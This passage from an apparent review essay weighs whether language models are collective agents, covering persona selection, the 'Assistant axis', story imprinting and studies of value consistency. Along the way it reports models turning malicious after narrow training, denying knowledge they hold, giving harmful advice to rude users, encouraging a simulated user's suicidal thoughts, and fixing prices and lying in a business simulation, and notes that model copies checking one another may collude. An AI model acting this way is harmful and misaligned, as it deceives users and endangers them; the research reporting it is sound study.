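A company could also lose its members. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, retells a 1986 story by the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen. Personless Corporation, a publicly owned widget maker, buys back all its shares, fires its employees and hands management over to computers. It can still enforce its contracts and must perform them, and it still supports political candidates and gives to local charities. Dan-Cohen argued that losing all its people changed little about its legal status.

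The story was far-fetched in 1986, but Reyes thinks newer technology makes something close to it possible. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) likewise predicts that a corporation will become fully automated once AI makes its decisions.

This case gives a defender some help. If the company was an agent when it had members, and its computers now pursue the same aims under the same policies, it would be odd to say that the agent no longer exists. An agent that began as a group can apparently outlast its members' participation. It is less clear that what remains is a group agent, since List defines group agents as organized collectives and Personless Corporation no longer contains a collective. Dan-Cohen himself suggested that it was useful to think of corporations as intelligent machines. The company's legal status can't settle the question, because it stays the same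 whether the company has ten thousand employees or none.

The company also differs from a language model in its history. Its managers once adopted those policies on its behalf, through procedures that made them the company's policies. The people who wrote a model's training text, such as the man who complained about his landlord on a web forum, didn't adopt anything on the model's behalf.

The common law resembles a model's training text more closely. English judges built it over centuries by deciding one case at a time. Most of them are now dead, and most were trying to settle the dispute in front of them rather than write a code. Lawyers can nevertheless extend their decisions to a question that no judge considered. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should interpret the law, as far as they can, as if a single author, "the community personified",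 had created it.

A defender of the view that language models are collective agents can use the common law to show that many people can produce a fairly coherent body of judgments without organizing themselves for the purpose. But the common law isn't an agent, because it has no goals of its own and without courts nobody would have to pay damages under it. Today's judges apply it, and they can overrule earlier decisions.

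The defender could try to combine the two cases by supposing that the last judge retires and leaves a computer system to decide disputes by the common law. The system would act, thousands of judges would have shaped its standards, and it could handle new questions. This is perhaps the closest analogy for a language model on the collective view. Even so, the retired and dead judges wouldn't be members of the system, but would be related to it as the villagers are to the girl they brought up.

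### What a language model might be instead

Someone who gives up premise 4 can still keep much of the collective view. Zhao and colleagues accept that a model has a collective origin but don't treat it as an agent. They work from a materialist theory of knowledge, in which people come to understand things by acting, failing and correcting themselves. They use the term "collective empiricism" for the way a model turns a huge record of human experience into answers that sound experienced, though it has no practice of its own. For example, a model can explain what usually goes wrong in a software project without ever having faced the consequences of a failed one.

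Zhao and colleagues write that "AI is not a real collective subject". When members of a human group disagree, one side may defeat or absorb the other, and the group's position reflects the interests and power of people who have to live with the result. Zhao and colleagues argue that nothing like this happens in a model, which can support one position in one answer and the opposite in the next, depending on what the user wants.

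This describes a base model well, because its context gives some contributors more weight than others without settling their disagreements. Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT similarly, as a "library-that-talks", and Farrell draws a similar picture in the Ouija-board comparison that Carrigan quotes.

The comparison with a library is less convincing for a model that spends a day repairing a program, because a library can't detect that a test has failed. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that language models can take goals in ordinary language and partly evaluate whether they have achieved them, which comes close to meeting List's conditions. Arguing either side on request doesn't disprove agency, since barristers do it too. Being responsible for one's judgments may require bearing their consequences, but agency doesn't, since List's robot is an agent without bearing them.

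Another option is to treat a deployed model as an individual agent with a collective origin, like the girl from the village. This explains why a model's opinions resemble those of a crowd and why it keeps working without the crowd's continued involvement. Cappelen and Dever's argument fits this position because they infer what a system believes and wants from what it does, without reference to who taught it.

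A language model may be less unified than the word "individual" suggests, though. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks which of the things associated with a language model would have a mind. It proposes coherence in desires or values as one criterion and takes seriously the possibility that a single model hosts several minds. Consciousness would be another criterion. Jonathan Birch, whose work it discusses, thinks the only plausible candidates for a conscious subject are the physical implementation of a model and the single pass of computation that produces one token. If each pass were a subject, thousands of subjects would produce a long answer. Even if a model hosted several minds, it would be a group agent only if they were organized to act as one.

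The remaining option is that the group agent is the company that runs the model. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. If the claim later fails, she complains to the insurer, which has the contract, the money and the power to correct or withdraw the assistant. Pettit's test is whether a group can make commitments and answer for them, and by that test the insurer is the agent she is dealing with. The model does a job in the insurer's decision structure that a claims clerk used to do. This position also fits what we know about the model's goals, which come largely from people in companies.

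An insurer and a hospital may both use the same model without either having trained it. Anyone can also download some models and run them at home, where they have the same beliefs and can pursue the same kinds of goals without being part of any company. Whether a model is part of a group agent therefore depends on who is using it and for what. Being part of a company doesn't prevent a model from being an agent in its own right, just as it doesn't prevent a claims clerk from being one.

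## Other accounts: one character, many characters or a cultural technology

Unlike a human claims clerk, who has one body, a language model doing the same job may be answering thousands of other people at the same moment, and it can write as other characters as easily as it writes as a clerk. So anyone who rejects the four-premise argument for a group agent still has to say what the agent is, if there is one. Some researchers have proposed that it is a character, a conversation, or something more like a grove of trees than a person, while others have proposed that there is no agent.

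### One character selected from many

A network that predicts the text of novels has to work out what each character would do next, much as a novelist does. In one example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's version, David gives her a lukewarm reference. The passage makes sense only if something in the network keeps track of what each character wants and knows.

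Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, think that pretraining teaches a network a huge range of personas in this way, including real people, fictional characters and the robots of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Their persona selection model treats each post-training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Training on an example raises the probability of personas that would have given its reply and lowers the probability of the others. This is the same reasoning as in the mixture formula, with personas in place of contributors, except that the effect of post-training lasts beyond a single conversation, unlike that of a prompt. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so if a user fills a prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, an Assistant that agrees to everything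 may become more probable.

The best evidence comes from narrow training that changes a model's behavior on other tasks. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the training made malicious personas more likely. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because writing it was then helpful. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of American states as 38.

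In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it makes the model misbehave more, and suppressing it makes the model misbehave less. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to undo the misalignment, which would be surprising if training had built new values from nothing.

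Assistants also describe themselves as the account would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. *The Artificial Self* adds that newer assistants sometimes wrongly claim to be ChatGPT, because they learn how an assistant talks from earlier models' output as well as from developers' instructions.

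A defender of the collective view could explain some of this without personas. If the people who post sabotaged code also post hostile remarks, training that gives their writing more weight would produce both. But in another experiment, researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place. The same explanation doesn't work here, because no contributor is a Terminator and the screenwriters presumably don't share its aims.

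The same problem arises with every villain in the training text. A crime novelist who writes a murderer's eloquent defense of murder adds a persona to the text without endorsing murder. The collective view requires training to combine contributors' judgments, but much of what a model learns about how people think and argue doesn't express the writers' own judgments.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything an assistant does. At one extreme they place the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, on which the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. One of their experiments is evidence against the simplest form of the second view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which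 a coin flip decides between a dice puzzle, which the model likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it doesn't. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model was about evenly split. Claude was writing the user's words, so the preference affected more than the Assistant's own lines. That could mean that the network itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, and Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment decides between these explanations.

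They also describe an intermediate possibility that looks a lot like group agency. Suppose a network has learned two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as Alice until someone mentions the Olympics and then switch to Bob. The system would then deny having information that it has, even though Bob is sincere and Alice never gets the question. This resembles the case of the workers who each opposed giving up their pay rise but whose company gave it up anyway. But the members of this small collective are Alice and Bob, so the example doesn't support the claim that a model's contributors form a collective.

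### The Assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among the characters a model can play. They tested Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, they wrote five instructions and asked 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers. A second model judged whether the answers were in character. The researchers then averaged the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) over the answers that passed, and looked for the main directions in which these averages varied across roles.

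Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The most important direction was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, set by the roles nearest each end, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of the consultants' end. But it was somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions.

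This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assistant speaks as the average contributor, because an average should fall near the center and the Assistant is at an edge. The roles most like it include generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. Fool, zealot and narcissist are among the least like it in Gemma and Llama, although many people who write are foolish or zealous. The result depends on the list of roles, which Claude Sonnet 4 helped to compile. A list with fewer supernatural roles and more ordinary occupations might have put the edge somewhere else.

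In Qwen and Llama, the second most important direction ran from collective characters such as swarm, hive and egregore (a mind that a group supposedly creates by thinking together) to individual ones such as teenager, amateur and procrastinator. The Assistant fell between the two groups. This shows only which characters the Assistant resembles when it talks, not what a language model is.

Post-training doesn't seem to have created these directions. When Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the answers that the post-trained version had written, its activations varied along nearly the same directions. This shows that the base model already distinguished the characters in the same way. This is slightly weaker than showing that it could already play the Assistant, because it was reading the answers, not writing them.

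Models also drop the Assistant character easily. When Lu and colleagues altered the activations to push a model away from the Assistant's end, it took on other identities more readily, and a harder push often made it mystical and theatrical. Ordinary conversation could do the same, especially if the user was distressed or wanted the model to reflect on its own workings. In one test, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range reduced such behavior. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. A user therefore talks to one character most of the time, but the model can leave that character without being asked.

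### A patchwork of other people's traits

Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgamation of many archetypes. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) warn that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant may end up with values nobody intended.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how easily a fragment can enter through training. The researchers had a model write 6,000 short stories in which one human character helps another. In some of them, the person seeking help becomes rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on versions of the collection with 0, 100 or 2,000 of these sabotage stories. To test the results, another model posed as a user and asked the Assistant for advice in twelve new situations, 60 times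 each, either staying polite or insulting it midway.

After training with 100 sabotage stories, 1.7 percent of the total, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without any such stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the Assistant gave careful advice until the user insulted it, and then recommended bypassing the breaker.

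Tastes transferred too. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at her distaste, for instance when her fingers stop mid-keystroke. After training on 4,000 of these stories, Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone.

Some characters influenced the Assistant more than others. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, the Assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees, unless a system prompt made the model unhelpful, in which case it mostly picked up the crow habit. Characters from Yale or Cambridge also had more influence than characters from the University of Northern Iowa, although their universities played no part in the stories.

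*Story Imprinting* suggests that these findings may conflict with the persona selection model, probably because the Assistant wrote the stories at a user's request, and writing about a saboteur is poor evidence of being one. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully. Their account may still fit the findings if the network learns something about helpful characters in general and the Assistant is one of them. That would also explain why resemblance matters.

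The collective view has more trouble with this finding. If pretraining works like these small experiments, people's influence on an assistant isn't proportional to how much they write about a subject. A writer who portrays experts as patient and polite would have more effect than one who writes just as much but portrays them as surly. The characters' traits may also have little to do with what either writer believes.

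Minder and colleagues propose replacing the patchwork with a character that the developer designs. They had a model insert comments, 53 tokens long on average, into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining set. In each comment, a first-person narrator reflects on the passage in light of a written constitution. A special marker preceded each comment so that the network could learn to tell this voice from all the others. Post-training then attached the voice to the assistant. The comments made up about half a percent of the training text.

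Their larger network had three billion parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and was trained on 500 billion tokens. When the comments were present from the start, it ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values. Networks trained on the comments only near the end of pretraining, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest. In moral dilemmas unlike any in training, introducing the comments early rather than late raised the rate of safe choices by 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a smaller network. The benefit shrank if the post-training examples didn't match the new voice.

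If the method also works for large models, an assistant could get its knowledge from millions of people and its values from a document that a few people wrote. The collective origin of an assistant's values would then be a result of current training methods, which developers could change.

### Which individual a user talks to

The Assistant can appear in a million conversations at once, so the persona selection model leaves open whether there is one Assistant or a million. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user is talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him attribute beliefs and desires on the basis of behavior without deciding whether they are the real thing. *Where is the Mind?* sets out the four main candidates for this quasi-agent and his reasons for choosing among them:

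- **The model** is the mathematical function that the network's design and weights define. It is abstract, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.
- **A physical instance** is a piece of hardware running the model. But a provider may process a user's first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California, and each machine serves many other people at the same time.
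- **A virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This fits better, but some services switch from one model to another partway through.
- **A thread** is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers prefers this candidate because it lasts as long as the conversation does.

Any of these choices is awkward for the distilled-collective thesis, which says that a trained model is an agent. If Chalmers is right, a model is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent, collective or otherwise. A defender could apply the thesis to threads instead, but there would be millions of group agents with the same members, most lasting a few minutes.

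Birch doubts that anything lasts even that long. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect the computation that produces one token to the computation that produces the next. This connection is much weaker than the one between a person's mind yesterday and today, so he calls the impression of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

*Where is the Mind?* replies that Birch has left out how these networks work. As a network processes each token, it stores vectors that summarize its processing so far, and later passes retrieve them through attention. In Llama 3 70B, the pass that follows the hundredth token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000, such links to earlier passes, each carrying 128 numbers. Later passes therefore use the results of earlier processing as well as the words it produced. The paper concludes that this favors virtual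 instances over threads, even in a conversation that switches models.

Birch could reply that anyone with the transcript and the weights can recalculate the stored vectors, so in one sense the vectors contain nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. Whether this matters depends on what makes earlier and later thoughts part of the same mind. The stored vectors are enough if earlier thoughts only have to cause later ones, but not if the later stages must preserve something that no one could recover from a written record.

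A prompt can also change a model's character mid-conversation. To account for this, *Where is the Mind?* adds two candidates, the persona within one virtual instance and the persona across a whole model. The second has become more plausible since researchers found "persona vectors", directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery and that both prompts and training can shift. If the same measurable pattern produces the Assistant's behavior in every conversation, there is some reason to regard the Assistant as one individual with many conversations.

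### A grove of aspens

There may be no correct way to count AI agents. Pando, a grove in Utah, has about 47,000 aspen trunks that share one root system and the same genes. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each looks like a separate tree, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Kulveit (2025) argues in *The Pando Problem* that AI systems differ from humans in this respect at least as much as Pando does. A person's body, memory, character and motives go together, so we don't need to specify which of them we mean when we say the person did something. In AI systems, these don't always go together. One network can support both a polite character and a devious one, and a developer could probably recreate a character fairly well by training a different network to imitate it.

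Kulveit thinks that applying human ideas about individuals to language models leads to two opposite mistakes. People expect an assistant to have stable motives, and read too much into what it does in one artificial dilemma. They also fail to expect cooperation between systems that look separate. He illustrates the second mistake with a person who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls the left hand knows what the right is about to do. Schemes that use copies of a model to check one another may have the same weakness.

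Kulveit's list of individuals includes a collective "We" made up of all the leading AI systems. Their developers train them on similar text in similar ways, so they might pursue the same ends without communicating. He compares them to European colonizers, who transformed continents although many of them acted separately. This "We" would consist of AI systems, not the people whose writing they learned from. The comparison also doesn't show that the systems would form a group agent. The colonizers had similar aims and a huge combined effect, but much of what they did as a population can be explained by the goals of separate people and companies, as movements in wheat prices can. Kulveit claims only that it may occasionally be useful to think of "the AIs" as acting together.

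The Pando argument weakens one objection to the collective view, that a model doesn't look like a committee, because a model doesn't look like a person either. But the argument counts equally against applying the theory of companies to language models wholesale. Companies also have features that usually go together, such as members, rules and assets, and a model has them only in part.

### Libraries, markets and a price-fixing shopkeeper

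*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and groups models with the inventions that let people use what others know. These include cultural technologies such as writing, print and libraries, which pass information on, and social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, which also reorganize it. A model condenses text much as the price of wheat condenses what many traders know. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

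All these summaries leave things out, and what they leave out affects who gains. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't need to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach the higher grade. They kept the difference in price, and farmers found it hard to explain how the grading cheated them. The same questions about what is left out and who gains apply to a model that condenses what millions of people have written, but people who think of the model as a mind may never ask them.

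Farrell and colleagues argue that an agent needs more than a summary of what people have written. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that large models only sample text from a distribution, have no conception of truth, and won't become agents by getting bigger. They attribute the impression that models are agents to our habit of passing on information through stories about invented agents, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

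In their later paper, Farrell and Shalizi also deny that bureaucracies and markets have anything that "can reasonably be described as intentionality". So on their view, the organizations that a model is supposed to resemble aren't agents either. This is consistent, but they must then explain the behavior of large organizations without ascribing goals to them, and List's argument that we can't do so is fairly strong.

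The behavior of recent models is a bigger difficulty. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. It conspired with other sellers to fix prices, which the researchers hadn't suggested, and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. It no doubt learned how from text about ruthless traders, but the best way to predict its next move is to ask what would raise its profits. Programming agents that test and repair their own code also perceive, act and revise, at least within a task.

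Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 paper cites research by Hägele and others finding that models tend to become "hot messes" as they continue reasoning. But models that regularly complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day can't be as incoherent as that suggests. The claim that large models aren't agents was easier to defend in March 2025, when the first of the two papers appeared.

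Their positive claim has held up better, and it doesn't depend on the negative one. A central bank is a social technology in their sense, because it reduces an economy to a few figures and acts on them, and List would also call it a group agent. Their remark about Peter Rabbit is close to the persona selection model, since Marks and colleagues also think that the user is dealing with a character. Unlike a character in a book, though, this one can take actions that affect the user, such as moving money out of a bank account.

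### An argument inside one model

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, mainly by rewarding correct results. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these chains often read like a discussion among several people. (James Evans, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Farrell.) The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary assistants, including the ones built on the same base models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each chain for four kinds of behavior: asking and answering questions, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

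Kim and colleagues compared the models problem by problem and controlled for chain length, since longer chains have more room for every behaviour. DeepSeek-R1's chains were 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46, 38 and 34 points, and its chains were also 29 points more likely to contain open conflict. DeepSeek-R1's chains contained more disagreement when the problems were harder. In one chain, where the task was to rewrite a sentence, a suggestion is followed by the objection "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original."

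Two interventions suggest that the conversational form matters, even though what Gemini labeled as a quarrel may be ordinary self-correction. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and accuracy rose. They also trained small models with three billion parameters on a number puzzle called Countdown. Although the training rewarded only correct answers in the right format, the models began to question themselves and switch perspectives. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

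Kim and colleagues compare this to the collective intelligence of human groups. The comparison fits better than it would for a base model, in which the contributors never have to answer one another. In a chain of thought, the model generates an objection to a claim and has to resolve it before continuing, much as the groups List and Pettit describe check a straw vote against what they have already accepted.

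But the voices are not those of the contributors. They appear when the model starts on a problem and disappear when it finishes, and training has kept them because they help the model reach the right answer, whether or not anyone ever held the opinions they express. They all come from one set of weights, so they probably share blind spots that separate people wouldn't, as Kulveit's fencing hands do. A woman may reason better by arguing with herself about whether to sell her house, but she is still one person. Even if the voices did amount to a group agent, its members would be the voices rather than the contributors.

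### What each account predicts

| Account | Prediction that sets it apart | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled collective | An assistant's values follow the balance of its contributors' opinions, even if the characters in the text and the post-training stay the same | None of these experiments varied contributors' opinions alone |
| One selected character | Training on a narrow habit can bring out a whole character, even one unlike any contributor | The Terminator experiment supports it; story imprinting may not fit |
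| Thread | The same quasi-agent continues when a conversation passes to another model | No direct test |
| Virtual instance | Something beyond the transcript is lost when the model changes | Attention provides a mechanism, but nobody has shown that the loss matters |
| Pando | Systems with similar training coordinate without communicating | Mostly analogies |
| Cultural technology | Bigger models summarize and recombine text better but don't come to pursue goals | Agents in 2026 count against it |
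| Society of thought | Rewarding only correct answers makes a model argue with itself more | The Countdown experiments support it in small models |

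## Whether models hold consistent values

These accounts also differ over how consistent a model's values should be, and researchers have run many more experiments on this question. Some report that large models have coherent values, while others report that models repeatedly contradict themselves. They disagree partly because "consistent" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of consistency

Take again the user who asks an assistant whether it is wrong to eat meat. Its answers could be consistent in any of these ways:

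- It answers the same way whenever she asks the same question in the same words.
- It answers the same way when she rewords the question, for example by asking whether eating meat is acceptable.
- Its answers to connected questions don't contradict each other. If it says that eating any animal is wrong, it doesn't also say that eating fish is fine.
- Its choices fit a single ranking. If it would rather she gave up meat than flying, and flying than driving, it would also rather she gave up meat than driving.

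Economists often express a ranking as a utility function, which gives each outcome x a number U(x) such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Such a function exists only if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. The preferences must also be transitive, so a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If the chooser prefers z to x instead, the preferences form a cycle.

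A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an extreme case, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the base version of Mistral Nemo survey questions about policy. It answered "Support" to every question when the options read "Support/Oppose", and "Oppose" to every question when they read "Oppose/Support". Its answers were perfectly predictable for a given wording, but it had no view on any policy that stayed the same when the options were reversed.

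### What each view predicts

If a model is a mere aggregate and always gives its most likely answer, it should contradict itself where its contributors' majorities (weighted by how much each contributor writes) do, as in the example of the tram and the tax freeze. Rankings have the same problem. Suppose a third of contributors rank three policies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although no contributor's do. The Marquis de Condorcet analyzed this paradox in 1785.

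An organized group agent would resolve conflicts between its contributors' majority views, so it should contradict itself less often than those majorities do, and some of its answers should go against what most contributors wrote. If the model is a single character, its values should be about as consistent as that character's, so a wise adviser would contradict herself less often than a muddled one.

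These predictions overlap too much for a consistency score to distinguish between them. A model that rarely contradicts itself might be an organized group, a principled character or an average of people who mostly agree. A poor score doesn't rule out a single character either, because people are inconsistent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) point out that what people say they would pay for something depends on how the question is framed. But they add that gross violations of transitivity are rare in people once researchers allow for random noise in the answers.

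### Evidence for a single ranking

The main evidence for coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, or physicists discovering a new particle. They then showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, ten times in each order. To these choices they fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

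P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 84 percent and a gap of 2 gives 98 percent.

The researchers fitted the function to some comparisons and used it to predict others. For GPT-4o, the function predicted the preferred outcome 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with general ability, correlating at about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if every choice were a coin flip.

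Mazeika and colleagues could also predict larger models' preferences well from a simple calculation on the models' internal activations. This suggests that the ranking is more than a statistical summary of the answers, and they conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

This is good evidence that the choices fit a ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking belongs to a single agent. Nearly everyone who writes about money would rather have $5,000 than a mug, so averaging their views would give the same preference. When outcomes differ this much, even combining many people's preferences would rarely produce a cycle.

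### Harder tests

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the same collection and made each one gradually better or worse. A statement about a recession, for instance, became a ladder of seven versions, from the deepest recession to the mildest. After an audit, they kept 100 ladders. They had models choose between every rung and each of 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times per pair. However often a model chooses a mild recession over some other outcome, it should choose an even milder one at least as often.

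Across 16 model configurations, models chose each rung's statement at least as often as the previous rung's in an average of 59.5 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest rate, 80.1 percent, though Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders. Yet when models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't reliably apply this when comparing a version with something else.

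The test is strict, because a ladder fails if a higher rung wins even one fewer of its 20 trials than the rung below. If each of the six steps independently had a 92 percent chance of passing, only 61 percent of ladders would pass. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that rejects all seven rungs every time produces a flat line, which counts as a pass. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1 percent of the lines passed but only 58.0 percent showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22 percent passed without the model clearly responding to the ladder. Those responses may be coherent if the alternative was much better than any rung, but they provide little evidence about whether the model's values extend to new cases.

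The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Someone can always prefer $5,000 to a mug and still waver between $5,000 and a holiday as the holiday gets slightly longer. The results do differ on whether larger models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore not continue among today's models, although one model family is limited evidence.

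Ford and colleagues tested prices instead of rankings. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user's preferences and asked what various flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to her. A model that estimates she would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another should also estimate that she would be indifferent between them if the second cost $60 more. Each model answered nine sets of such questions. For five models, no assignment of dollar values could reproduce the average answers to any of the sets. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no assignment could reproduce the average answers to four of them. The best assignment missed by 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

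However, the two ways of asking clearly favored opposite options in only 2.1 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. A model can rank options fairly consistently without pricing them consistently, so this result is compatible with that of Mazeika and colleagues. The result also concerns how well a model represents someone else's preferences, which may differ from how coherent its own values are.

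A model's values may also depend on how much it writes. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. They inferred a model's values from its choice between two actions. They also asked it for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with those for its preferred values first, and inferred its values again from the order. The two measures were only weakly correlated in five families of models with seven to nine billion parameters, and post-training improved the match modestly. Some of the mismatch may come from small models' trouble following the instruction about order.

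A model can give different answers to the same question. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each tried five times to match emojis to tweets, at a temperature of only 0.2. More than half the tweets got inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematical problems stayed stable. The researchers call this inconsistency "swing". But several emojis may suit the same tweet, so choosing a different one hardly amounts to a change in values.

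In a larger survey, Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten basic values such as security, achievement and tradition. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Of the 21 models described in detail, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of any country's population. So a model's answers vary, but within a narrower range than a plain mixture of contributors would produce, which counts against regarding post-trained models as mere aggregates.

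Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer more than repeating it does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on personal dilemmas from Reddit for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story had a different point of view. Such a flip can be reasonable, because a person's account of their own quarrel deserves more suspicion than a bystander's.

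### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come closest to testing whether a model's contradictions arise from combining different points of view. They asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 cities (by population), 50 isotopes (by half-life) and 50 potential victims of a driverless car. The victims came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks the public whom such a car should spare.

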